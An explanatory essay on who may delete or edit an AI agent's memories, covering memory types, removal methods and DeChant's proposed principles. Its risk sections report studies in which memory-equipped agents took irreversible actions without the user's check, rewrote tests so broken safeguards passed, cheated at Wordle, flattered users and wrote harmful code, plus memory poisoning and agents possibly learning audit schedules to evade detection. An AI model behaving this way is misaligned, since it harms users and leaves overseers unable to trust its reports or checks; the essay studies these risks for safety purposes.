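# Who may delete or change an AI agent's memories

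## What an AI agent stores about its past

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to achieve a goal, such as booking a flight or repairing software. Most current agents combine a large language model (LLM), which produces text, with ordinary software that lets the model use tools and keep records between sessions. Engineers call these records the agent's memory. With them, an agent can resume an unfinished task, and users don't have to repeat themselves. The records also preserve things that people mentioned in passing and may not want kept.

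People disagree about who should control an AI agent's memories. The computer scientist Chad DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposed that users should be able to delete an agent's memories and that the agent should not be able to edit them. Some designers let the agent edit its own memories, while companies and public authorities have their own reasons to want records kept or destroyed. All of them assume that someone can identify a particular memory and keep, change or delete it. How far this is possible depends on what the store contains and how the contents got there.

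### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which concerns events a person took part in, from semantic memory, which concerns facts. In DeChant's example, remembering a trip to Paris uses episodic memory, while remembering that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Memory of facts about oneself can also be semantic, since people know the city of their birth without recalling the event. Psychologists often add procedural memory, which is memory of how to do things such as ride a bicycle.

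A newly trained language model can state facts and perform tasks, so it already has rough counterparts of semantic and procedural memory. It has no record of anything that happens after its developer deploys it. For an agent, episodic memory means the ability to store and retrieve records of those later events.

Some psychologists and philosophers would deny that a program can have episodic memory. Tulving described remembering as "mental time travel", a conscious awareness of one's past, and on that view even animals are "stuck in time". A rival view defines episodic memory by its content: what happened, when, and where. Experimenters found that scrub jays, which hide food, reliably behave as if they remember which food they hid, where they put it and how long ago. DeChant applies this functional definition to agents and sets aside whether they experience anything. *A Survey of Agent Memory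 in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and adds the outcome of the event. The functional definition is enough for disputes about deletion, because a dated note about someone's illness can harm that person whether or not the program experiences anything when it retrieves the note.

The three kinds are harder to keep separate in software than in theory. Older cognitive architectures such as Soar, a hand-built program that models human thinking, were designed to keep them in separate stores. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that in LLM agents, an episode, a fact and a skill are often the same sort of text entry with a different tag. Agents also turn one kind into another when they condense episodes into facts and preferences, or turn successful episodes into reusable procedures.

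### One appointment, five records

Suppose Helen books her trips through an AI travel agent. One Monday she asks it to move her Lisbon flight from Wednesday to Thursday, because her brother Paul is driving her to a cardiology appointment on Wednesday. The agent changes the booking. Over the following weeks, her message leads to several records.

| Record | What it contains | What the program made it from |
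|---|---|---|
| Raw turn | Helen's message, word for word, with the date and time | The conversation itself |
| Extracted fact | "Helen is a heart patient" | The raw turn |
| Weekly summary | "Helen moved Lisbon to Thursday because of a hospital visit; her brother Paul drove her" | All of that week's messages, plus facts already in the store |
| Embedding | A list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, for use in search | Any of the text records |
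| Planning habit | "For Helen, choose refundable fares and keep the day before a long flight free" | The summary, plus later trips that went well |

The raw turn is a source record, meaning the first stored record of the episode. The other four are derived records, because the program produced them from something already in the store. The extracted fact goes beyond what Helen said, since a single cardiology appointment does not make someone a heart patient. The planning habit no longer contains any medical words and would look harmless to anyone who read it alone. A person cannot read the embedding, but software can largely reconstruct a text from its embedding, so *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) rightly classes embeddings as derived data.

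### Where the information sits

On Monday afternoon Helen's message is in the context window, the text that the model receives for a single call. That text is gone when the call ends, unless the surrounding software saves some of it or supplies it again in the next call. Developers have enlarged context windows greatly, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a larger window does not by itself create lasting memory, because nothing in it carries over to later sessions automatically. It is also impractical to feed an agent its whole history each time. DeChant gives three reasons: reprocessing everything at every step wastes computation, an agent that runs for decades would accumulate more text than any window could hold, and models perform worse on very long inputs.

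Agents therefore usually keep their past in an external memory store, a set of files or a database separate from the model. All five of Helen's records could be stored there. This resembles retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages in an outside collection before it answers. But people put that collection together in advance, while an agent writes to its own store as it works and so also has to deal with removing what it wrote.

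Information can also end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. If the travel company later trained its model on old conversations, Helen's message might influence the weights without creating an entry that anyone could find and delete. Researchers call attempts to reverse this influence machine unlearning. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) requires that deletion remain meaningful after content has passed into a skill or into parameters, another word for weights.

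Some systems hold memories in a form between stored text and learned weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "latent" memory, held in the model's internal numerical states, from text-like memory and memory in parameters. In MemT-1.0, one such system described by Lin and colleagues, each new memory modifies a matrix of numbers while the learned weights stay fixed. To correct a fact in the matrix, an engineer would first need evidence linking particular changes in it to what the system later recalls.

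### From a message to an action

Hu and colleagues describe the life of a memory with three operations: formation (*F*), evolution (*E*) and retrieval (*R*). Let *M* be the contents of the store, *φ* the new material that a step produces, *o* what the agent currently observes, and *Q* the task. Then, at step *t*:

- The store changes: *M*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*F*(*M*ₜ, *φ*ₜ))
- The agent retrieves a selection: *m*ₜ = *R*(*M*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *Q*)
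- The agent acts: *a*ₜ = *π*(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*), where *π* is the rule, here the language model, that turns inputs into actions

Agents do not have to carry out every operation at every step. Some retrieve memories once at the start of a task, and others retrieve them continually.

Formation, or writing, determines what gets into the store. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three settings, in which the program keeps users' raw turns, only key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. Users sometimes ask the program to remember something, but more often the program stores it without being asked. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites earlier research on ChatGPT in which 96% of memory entries were created without a request from the user, and 28% contained personal information.

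Evolution, which many engineers call consolidation, merges duplicate memories, settles conflicts between them and condenses them. When new messages arrive, mem0, a widely discussed open-source memory layer, searches for related memories. It gives these to a language model along with the new messages and a few recent ones, and the model writes new facts or updates old ones. Because the input includes old memories, the program writes new memories partly from old ones. In one test by Ameur and colleagues, a model produced 967 derived records from 2,795 turns of conversation.

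Condensing a chat history removes detail, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues planted random code strings in chat histories and then questioned agents to extract them. When the store held raw turns, an agent built on Gemma 3 12B revealed 73% of the strings. When it held only key facts, the agent revealed 29%, while the share of questions about the user that it answered correctly fell only from 57% to 52%. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 more natural secrets, and a small model copied the exact secret into a derived record in 14 cases and at least its topic in 22. A summary can drop a random string more easily than a sentence about a hospital visit, so the first experiment probably understates how much of Helen's message would survive condensation.

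To retrieve memories, the software turns the current request into an embedding, compares it with the stored embeddings and adds the closest matches to the prompt. Chen and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as directions in space. They vary the number of matches from one to six.

The retrieved text then shapes the action. In May, Helen asks for a flight to Oslo. The search returns the planning habit, and the program offers her only refundable fares. She sees more expensive tickets because of her March message, even though neither that message nor the word "cardiology" is in the prompt. If she accepts one, the program logs a new episode that appears to confirm the habit.

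### Who may hold power over the store

Helen has the most obvious claim to have a say over the records. Paul also has a claim, since two of them mention him, although he has never used the program. The agent itself may have permission to alter its records. Other parties include the operator, here the travel company, and often a separate provider that supplies the model or the memory software. A court may order a company to preserve records, while a privacy law may require the same company to erase them. DeChant warns that governments might also demand access to an agent's memories, or obtain it secretly.

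Each of these parties can have some powers over a memory but not others. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which describes a system for planning tasks on mobile phones, lists reading, creating, modifying, deleting and sharing as operations that access control should govern. For systems with many users, it recommends checking who is making the request, who owns the memory and whether the requester may perform the operation. These checks must cover search as well as direct access. Otherwise Paul could learn of Helen's appointment by asking the program the right question, without opening her file.

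In practice, the power to read comes before the others, because people must know a record exists before they can ask for its removal. Jarin and colleagues audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, using invented people with unusual personal details. On average, users could see about 20% less than the agents stored. This is an estimate because the companies do not publish how their memory works, so the auditors had to infer its contents from the agents' answers. Products also store records of the past in separate parts. Ding and colleagues note that in ChatGPT, deleting a saved memory and deleting the chat it came from are separate operations.

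Users, agents and operators may all be able to add and change records. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulation could require developers to let users inspect, add to, modify and delete an agent's memory, and could stop them from hiding the controls deep in a settings menu. Ding and colleagues count the summarizing component as a separate party, with only the authority it inherits from its sources. This view is useful for the extracted fact about Helen, because the component that wrote "heart patient" had only one sentence about one appointment as its source.

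*MMLA* (2026), a proposed memory architecture, separates permission to delete from the ordinary permission to write. Deciding whose permission counts is harder. *AIM* (2026), a framework for memory shared by several people, has rules for checking the system that forbid users from deleting memories that belong to someone else and tie updates to the user who supplied the information. These rules would stop other customers from deleting Helen's memories, but they would also give Paul no say over the sentence about him, because Helen supplied it. Ownership is even less clear if the planning habit leaves her account. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* keeps private memories separate from shared experiences, which other users' sessions can use after processing has reduced the personal detail.

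Restoring an agent's earlier state is useful, for example after a fault or an attack, but it can also undo a deletion. If Helen removes her message on Tuesday and the operator reloads Monday's backup on Wednesday, the message is back. Lin and colleagues identify this conflict between restoration and erasure. There is little research on restoring state. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, 269 dealt with retrieval, 66 with forgetting and only 27 with any form of rollback, their term for undoing changes or their effects.

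### Grades of removal

Users speak of deleting a memory as though it were one act, but software offers several, and they differ in what remains afterwards.

The mildest is *hiding*, where the record stays in the store but ordinary retrieval skips it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every old version of a memory but excludes outdated ones from normal retrieval unless someone asks for them. Other systems let memories fade by lowering their weight in the search ranking. Ding and colleagues object that fading does not satisfy a deletion request, since the right query can still retrieve the record. In the notation above, hiding changes *R* but not *M*.

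*Removal from search* goes further by taking the record out of the index, so that no search finds it, although the text may still be in the database. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, does this temporarily. When a user deletes an episode, the system removes any group summary that the deletion has made outdated, and returns it to search only after rewriting it. Helen's weekly summary would disappear from search until the program had rewritten it without the hospital visit.

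*Deletion* ordinarily means removing a record from the live store, so that a normal request for it fails. The data may still be on the disk. Ameur and colleagues explain that deleted rows can stay in unused database pages, deleted embeddings in index files, and everything in backups. They read the code of mem0 version 2.2.1 and found that its delete operation wrote the memory's old text into a history table.

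A *tombstone* is a marker left in place of a removed record. In *MMLA*, it retains enough about the record's identity and version to stop an outdated copy from reintroducing the record, but it doesn't mean that anyone has erased the backups or the source documents. Chen and colleagues use the word slightly differently. They replace the sensitive words with a redaction label in every text layer and then recompute the embeddings. Both kinds of marker reveal that something was there, and the travel company would learn a good deal about Helen from a label reading "health item removed".

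*Expiry* sets a date after which a record should no longer be in use, but it doesn't delete the record by itself. Under MMLA's rules, an expired entry stays unchanged until someone with authority purges it. That person must first check for archives, other copies and legal holds (orders to preserve evidence).

The last grade, *destroying the key*, works on records that the system encrypted when it wrote them. Without the key, no one can read the encrypted copies, even in backups that can't be reached to overwrite, so engineers use this method when they cannot wipe the storage itself. It does not affect copies that left the system in readable form. Within the system, which records it makes unreadable depends on how the designers assigned the keys. If each record has its own key, destroying the one for Helen's message leaves the extracted fact, the summary and the planning habit still readable.

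## Why remembered episodes are thought to be risky

An agent's records affect what it does and what it tells people. DeChant argued that this creates four risks. An agent could keep up a deception for a long time, retain knowledge that its user would rather it forgot, become harder to predict, or learn enough about its own circumstances to evade safety checks.

When DeChant made this argument in 2025, it was fair to call it speculative. He conceded that many of these risks had not yet appeared in deployed systems, though he thought this made it the right time to study them. Models without lasting memory also deceive people, leak secrets and misread instructions, so an experiment is informative about memory only if it compares the same agent with and without its memories. Researchers ran several such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. These provide strong evidence on unpredictable behaviour and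 reasonably good evidence on privacy, but hardly any on deception or the evasion of checks.

### Sustained deception

A model can deceive without any memory. DeChant gives the example of a model that always denies that anything undesirable happened. A longer deception is harder to maintain because the agent has to keep track of both what it did and what it told people it did.

Suppose Helen's AI travel agent books the wrong date in March and tells her that the airline moved the flight. In June she asks why she paid a change fee. If the agent has no record of March, it can repeat the airline story only by chance, and it may give her the true reason from the invoice. If it has records of both the mistake and the story, it can repeat the story and not mention the invoice.

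An agent could also find its earlier statements outside its memory store. With access to Helen's email, for example, it could look up the message in which it blamed the airline. Episodic memory makes it easier and more routine for an agent to keep a deception consistent, but it may not be necessary. The same records could also expose the deception if the agent had not altered them, since an investigator could compare what the agent did with what it reported.

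DeChant cites as evidence an experiment that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a text scratchpad for writing out its reasoning, then pressured it to commit an illegal act in a simulation. According to DeChant, the model engaged in "strategic deception" about three times as often with the scratchpad as without it. He describes the scratchpad as a crude form of memory.

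The comparison is fair for scratchpads, but we can learn little from it about lasting memory. A scratchpad holds the reasoning for a task in progress, so it belongs to the context window and not to the memory store. Writing out intermediate steps also helps a model plan, so the extra deception may come from more reasoning and not from looking up the past. To separate the two, researchers would need to hold the amount of reasoning constant, vary only the agent's access to records of earlier sessions, and question it about the same event on several occasions. Until someone reports such a result, the mechanism is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown.

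### Unwanted retention of knowledge

DeChant expects invasions of privacy in three settings. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to monitor the others. A company could gather commercially valuable information through agents it sells or rents out. A government could search agents' memories for signs of political organising.

A model without episodic memory can already reveal what is in its current prompt, and sometimes what it learned in training. Episodic memory lets it reveal information for longer and to more people. If the travel agent stores a record of Helen's cardiology appointment, it could reveal the appointment in any later conversation, to anyone whose request retrieves that record, and not only in the conversation where she mentioned it.

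*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that an attacker who cannot see an agent's internal workings can extract private information from its stored interactions. It also showed that how much they can extract depends heavily on how the designers configured the memory.

Private information also leaks without an attack. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant, working as designed, retrieves the first patient's notes and uses them in its reply.

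An increase in leaks over time does not show that memory is causing them. The researchers first ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's leaks piled up over the months, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

In their main experiment, they kept the questions the same and varied only the length of the stored history. They built two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, and tested eight memory designs. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests, once with its memories and once without. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could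 trace the unsafe content to a retrieved record. Designs that searched broadly across the whole history reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50% as it grew. A design that kept only recent interactions stayed at about 10% to 20%.

The researchers picked requests that had already caused trouble for at least one design in a pilot run, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. With randomly chosen requests, they saw the same upward trend at lower rates. They counted outdated facts and unauthorised promises as violations, as well as privacy leaks. In one case, the agent summarised two employees' severance payments as a range of £15,000 to £25,000, then told a third employee to expect £20,000.

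A memory can also leak through a reply that never mentions it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives 15 random memories from a user's profile and carries out a routine task. An adversary then tries to work out from the output whether a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, was among the 15. In one example, the adversary did better than chance on a memory that the output did not discuss. Helen's planning habit could give her away in the same way, since an observer who noticed that she was always offered refundable fares might guess why.

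These experiments show that memory creates new opportunities for leaks. They are less relevant to DeChant's concern about companies and governments, which would not need to trick an agent if they could read its memory store directly. That danger depends on who has access to the store, so researchers cannot assess it by testing the agent.

### Episodes that mislead later planning

DeChant gives two reasons why memory makes an agent less predictable. The agent's developers cannot know in advance what it will remember, because that depends on the people and other agents it encounters after deployment. They also cannot foresee how it will use what it remembers.

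His example is a household robot that sees its owner go to the neighbour's apartment to borrow sugar. Later the owner asks the robot to bake cookies. The robot finds no sugar, recalls the earlier episode and walks into the neighbour's apartment. It had recorded the trip and the sugar but had not understood that the owner asked for permission first. The record may be accurate as far as it goes and still lead the robot to act badly.

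Examples in a prompt can mislead even a model without memory. Models can learn a new task from a few examples, and researchers have used carefully chosen examples, sometimes several hundred, to override a model's safety training. DeChant suggests that recalled episodes could have the same effect, because they also reach the model through its prompt. But software assembles recalled episodes automatically for each request, so a harmful combination could arise without anyone intending it.

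Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, put this kind of error into formal terms. Let *H* be the original interaction and *m* the memory made from it. They define three sets of situations:

- sc(*H*): those in which the lesson of the interaction really applies
- sc(*m*): those that the wording of the memory covers
- sc_π(*m*): those in which the agent *π* acts on the memory

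If sc(*m*) contains situations outside sc(*H*), the agent wrote the memory too broadly. If the agent acts in a situation outside both sets, it applied the memory too broadly when reading it. A raw transcript preserves the original interaction, so sc(*m*) = sc(*H*), and any unwarranted action based on it is a reading error.

Suppose the robot's correct lesson is "enter, if the neighbour has agreed", but it writes down only "enter". If it follows this note, it will enter wrongly whenever the neighbour has not agreed. If that happens on seven out of ten later occasions, the robot will be wrong 70% of the time, even though it remembered the action correctly. Following the full lesson exactly would have avoided all of these errors.

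To see whether real models do this, Liang and colleagues had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers loaded the note into a new session with a much more serious task, such as a payment run that contained a problem. They measured how often the agent took an irreversible action without asking the user or running a check that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did this without memories. With their own notes, Sonnet did it in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

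Much of the harm arose when the notes were written. An automated judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Raw transcripts of the same chores led to unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, and notes led to them more often in all eight comparisons for these two models. If the user later deleted the conversation but not the note, the more harmful record would usually remain.

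The sugar robot's error differs slightly from the errors of Liang and colleagues' agents. The robot never recorded that the owner asked permission, whereas the agents saw the limits of the permission and dropped or ignored them. Agents that misapply episodes they observed in full are unlikely to do better when they observed only part of an episode.

Remembered episodes affected feedback as well as permissions. With notes from users who had asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, compared with 21% without notes. With notes from users who had complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 instead claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

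Software tests gave the most worrying results. The agents first did legitimate maintenance, updating outdated tests for programs that were correct. They then faced 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard. In 82% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory. One altered test would pass only if an unknown user could delete files. Such edits hide the defect from anyone who relies on the test, but they are a misapplied habit and do not show an agent maintaining a lie over time.

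In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how agents change as they learn from their own work. They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They ran a coding agent built on the Qwen3-Coder-480B model through three rounds of software repairs, during which it distilled strategies from its past attempts. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before the repairs, and produced code that counted as a successful attack in 20.6% of cases.

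In a second experiment, they wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of actions and their ratings, followed by a new request for which the highly rated action would be wrong. One medical agent, whose history showed success from reassuring people, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this purpose, the figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often such histories arise.

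They also let a customer-service agent build up its own history over 100 simulated interactions. It behaved safely until round 60, then deteriorated abruptly, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before the deterioration, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and afterwards it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ding and colleagues argue more generally that developers can no longer establish an agent's safety by examining one episode at a time once the agent can treat its past as permission for future actions.

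*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with a mix of correct and misleading memories, and ran some of them without memories for comparison. Misleading memories led to far more unsafe answers to questions on matters such as health and finance. But they made almost no difference in tasks that required the agent to use tools, because the agents usually acted unsafely either way.

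| Unsafe behaviour | Model | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a required check on a serious task (Liang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 66–81% |
| Cheats on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions (Liang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
| The same coding tasks (Liang and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |
| Writes harmful code on request (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
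| Gives unsafe advice, first round (Xie and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% |
| Acts unsafely in a task with tools, first round (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B | 78.3% | 77.1% |

Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. In Liang and colleagues' tests for cheating, memories barely affected Fable 5, the strongest model tested. But notes from users who wanted stricter feedback led it to assert flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the newer ones cheated more with memory than the older ones did.

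Some of the decline may come from the amount of stored text rather than the content of any episode. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where agents work inside a user's computer and keep their memories in text files. They planted recognisable passwords and other credentials, then padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of routine, unrelated developer work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed the credentials more often as the padding grew. The experiment used only 20 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. If volume matters, deleting one bad episode would solve only part of the problem.

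Researchers also disagree about whether abstract memories are safer than detailed ones. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that harmless personal memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories. The effect was smallest with mem0, which stores fairly abstract memories, and large with A-MEM and MemOS, which store detailed episodes. But Liang and colleagues found condensed notes more dangerous than transcripts, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues saw more violations in designs that often retrieved summaries. The results probably differ because the studies examined different failures. A detailed life story can make a harmful request look reasonable, while a condensed note can omit the condition that made an action acceptable. Keeping only summaries may therefore reduce the first danger and increase the second.

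These are all laboratory results. Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models, designed their scenarios to provoke errors, and loaded the notes automatically, whereas a deployed agent might never retrieve the misleading note. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) reasonably concludes that research into persistent memory does not establish that such failures are uniformly common in deployed systems, but does justify separate controls over what agents write, retain, retrieve and delete. Of DeChant's four risks, unpredictability has the best experimental support.

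### Memories planted by attackers

DeChant mentions that a bad actor might deliberately assemble harmful memories. Security researchers call it memory poisoning when someone plants false or harmful content in an agent's memory to influence a later action. Attackers can also mislead an agent without memory by hiding instructions in a web page or document, but the effect normally ends with the session. Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker has gone, when the current prompt contains nothing suspicious to filter out.

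In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) cites earlier work in which attempts to plant poisoned content in an agent's memory succeeded up to about 99.8% of the time. An agent may not act on a planted record, so Louck also measured harmful actions across eight leading models. Attacks that disguised the content's source succeeded against existing defences in up to 68% of cases.

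Louck's defence reduced this to zero. It sets each record's authority by its origin, and later rewriting cannot raise that authority. The guarantee holds only if the system labels every origin correctly. It covers consequential actions such as payments, but not answers that a planted memory biases. Louck also created the benchmark, so independent tests would make the result more convincing. A delete button gives users limited protection against poisoning, because they would first have to recognise the planted record among their own.

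### Situational awareness and the timing of audits

Researchers use "situational awareness" for a model's ability to connect its general knowledge with its own circumstances. Some use the term more narrowly, for a model's knowledge of whether it is being tested or working for real users. DeChant argues that a model without episodic memory can have only very limited situational awareness, because it has no record of what it has done, whom it has dealt with or where it has failed. Most of the awareness that memory adds is useful. For example, an agent that remembers its failures can avoid tasks it does badly.

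DeChant warns that an agent could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and use them to avoid detection. A model without memory might already recognise a test from the wording of a prompt, because its training data may have described similar tests. An agent with a store of dated episodes could also discover that the travel company checks its fare recommendations in the first week of every month, which a model without memory could not.

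An agent might pick up such a pattern without planning to evade anyone. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the customer-service agent came to favour refunds because one had earned a high rating. If cautious recommendations earned good ratings only in the first week of the month, a similar process could make an agent cautious only in that week. This is an extrapolation, since Shao and colleagues did not give their agents a history of audits, and neither did Liang or Al-Tawaha and their colleagues.

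A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could audit two copies of an agent on a regular schedule, let only one remember the audits, and compare how each behaves on audited and unaudited days. They could then make the schedule random to see whether any difference disappears. In the meantime, random audits are an easy precaution, though they would not help if the agent recognised audits by their content.

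### What memory offers to safety

DeChant thinks that memory could make agents safer. He wants to preserve these benefits, so he proposes principles for controlling memory rather than concluding that agents should go without it.

Episodic memories could help people monitor agents. Agents increasingly do long tasks that no person can watch from start to finish, so people will depend on records to find out what happened. An activity log could supply much of this, and an agent does not need to be able to read it. DeChant believes that episodic memories could be more useful than a plain log because people could query them and compare episodes. He also suggests that governments could inspect memories to check that an agent with both civilian and military uses had served only peaceful purposes.

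Monitoring requires accurate records, but most of the notes in Liang and colleagues' study were broader than the events behind them, so an inspector who read only the notes would misunderstand what users had authorised. Raw records would serve better. Inspectors also need to look beyond the agent's replies, because an agent can leave a password out of its reply and still expose it elsewhere. For this reason, Al-Tawaha and colleagues searched log files and saved documents as well as visible answers.

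Memory can also help people explain an agent's behaviour, because they need an accurate history of what the agent did to work out why it did it. DeChant proposes that memories include what the agent perceived and some record of its internal states, such as its goals, so that investigators could see how the two combined to produce an action. If the travel agent had kept such a history, Helen could find out why it offers her only refundable fares.

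The most unusual benefit is that people can withhold information from an agent. Developers cannot yet reliably remove information from a model's weights, and even if they could, an agent with internet access might find the same information online. But an agent's own history is not generally public, and DeChant concludes that it is the easiest kind of information to withhold selectively. For instance, an operator could leave past audits out of the agent's memory so that it could not use them to work out the audit schedule.

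How well withholding an episode works depends on what else the agent can access. An agent that handles email can find messages it sent, and a coding agent can read the history of changes it made to a program. Withholding an episode also requires withholding whatever the agent has since derived from it.

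## The case for memories that users can delete and agents cannot edit

To keep an episode from an agent, someone needs the power to remove it, and the agent must not be able to put it back. DeChant would give this power to users. He proposes four principles:

1. People should be able to interpret an agent's memories accurately.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. Memories should be in a format that users can detach from the rest of the system.
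4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

He offers these as a guide for designers and did not test them experimentally. The two arguments for them are that users may need to remove some memories and that agents might falsify some.

### How the principles depend on one another

Helen cannot decide which of her travel agent's memories to delete unless she can find out what it has stored. DeChant calls text, pictures and video directly interpretable. But he expects designers to compress most memories, because raw video is bulky and hard to search, and people would then have to interpret them indirectly. Software could summarise an episode, perhaps reporting only the actions that raise safety concerns. It could also answer questions about whether the agent has ever done a particular thing, or compare two episodes and report the differences.

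If the agent writes the summaries and answers the questions in indirect interpretation, Helen depends on its account of its own past. Even under the fourth principle, the agent can then mislead her without changing any records. It would be safer for a separate program to do both.

Even a readable list may not be enough. *What should AI forget?* (2026) observes that users often have an incomplete idea of what AI systems remember and how those memories affect their behavior. Helen would have little reason to remove the planning habit, because it looks harmless.

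Deletion also depends on the third principle. In a widely held theory of human memory, the hippocampus stores a kind of index that points to sights, sounds and feelings stored elsewhere in the brain. An engineer could not cleanly remove one episode from a system built that way. DeChant therefore wants artificial memory to work differently, even if this may sacrifice some of the abilities that human memory provides. He thinks the most straightforward design would resemble retrieval-augmented generation, with episodes stored outside the model. The fourth principle also requires this separation. If an agent learned from each trip by adjusting its weights, every new trip could disturb the traces of earlier ones, and no one could protect them from change.

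The fourth principle in turn protects the first, since an agent that can rewrite its records can make them perfectly readable and false.

The second principle, however, can make the agent's memory less accurate. DeChant wants users to be able to add episodes that the agent never experienced, for instance as examples to follow. An inspector who later asked what the agent had done would get a wrong answer unless each added record named the person who supplied it.

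### The argument for user deletion

DeChant writes that users should have "complete control" over an agent's memories, and he regards the power to delete particular episodes as the most important part of it. His reasons fit into an argument with four premises:

1. An agent will store episodes that its user has good reason to want removed.
2. The user is usually the best judge of which episodes these are, and often cannot tell until later.
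3. As long as an episode is in the store, the agent may reveal it or base a plan on it.
4. Deleting the episode prevents this.

If all four are true, users should be able to delete the episodes they choose.

Privacy is the most familiar reason for the first premise. Helen mentioned her cardiology appointment to explain why she needed a different date, and once the agent has changed her flight, she gains little if it remembers the reason. Secrecy is a separate reason, because secret information may not be about a person. DeChant mentions trade and government secrets. A company that used an agent to prepare a takeover bid would want the agent's memories of that work deleted before it worked for anyone outside the team.

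The third reason is that whoever chooses an agent's memories has some control over its future plans, if the agent builds those plans from past episodes. The owner of the household robot could delete the trip to the neighbour's apartment, or add an episode that shows someone asking permission first. DeChant also suggests adding records of undesirable actions as warnings, so that the agent can recognise when it is starting to do something similar. An operator could give all its agents the same memories so that they behave alike, or keep one agent's memories from the others so that dangerous information does not spread.

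Others have also concluded that this control is important. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, makes the general claim that memory can change an agent's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what people want from it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that goals and values could spread between copies of a model through shared memory banks. It adds that tests before deployment may then reveal less about the models people actually use.

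*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games, and hid the solution where a model could find it by cheating. Three models cheated, often only after several honest games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. The researchers did not test whether deleting the first episode would stop the cheating, so the result does not prove that deletion works. But it suggests that an accurate memory of a successful shortcut can be harmful, and that a user would have reason to remove it or at least mark it as a warning.

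The second premise is more doubtful. Users may be the best judges of what they want forgotten, but they have to notice a memory before they can judge it. *What should AI forget?* objects that current controls leave users to repair memory one item at a time, and proposes keeping certain kinds of information out by default. Other memories could expire automatically. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which examines how AI companions should use memory, one participant preferred that the companion not remember a temporary mood, but said a week was enough if it had to. Such rules would leave users fewer memories to find and delete. But no rule can anticipate every reason a person might have for wanting something forgotten, so users would still need the power to delete.

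The fourth premise assumes that nothing derived from the episode remains, which is false for Helen's message if only the raw turn is deleted. The argument also gives users a strong claim to remove episodes but not complete control over them, because it doesn't rule out that others could have a claim to keep them.

### The argument against editing by the agent

DeChant gives two reasons for the fourth principle, that agents should not be able to edit their memories. The general reason is that monitoring and explanation both depend on accurate memories. The more specific reason is that an agent might gain by falsifying them.

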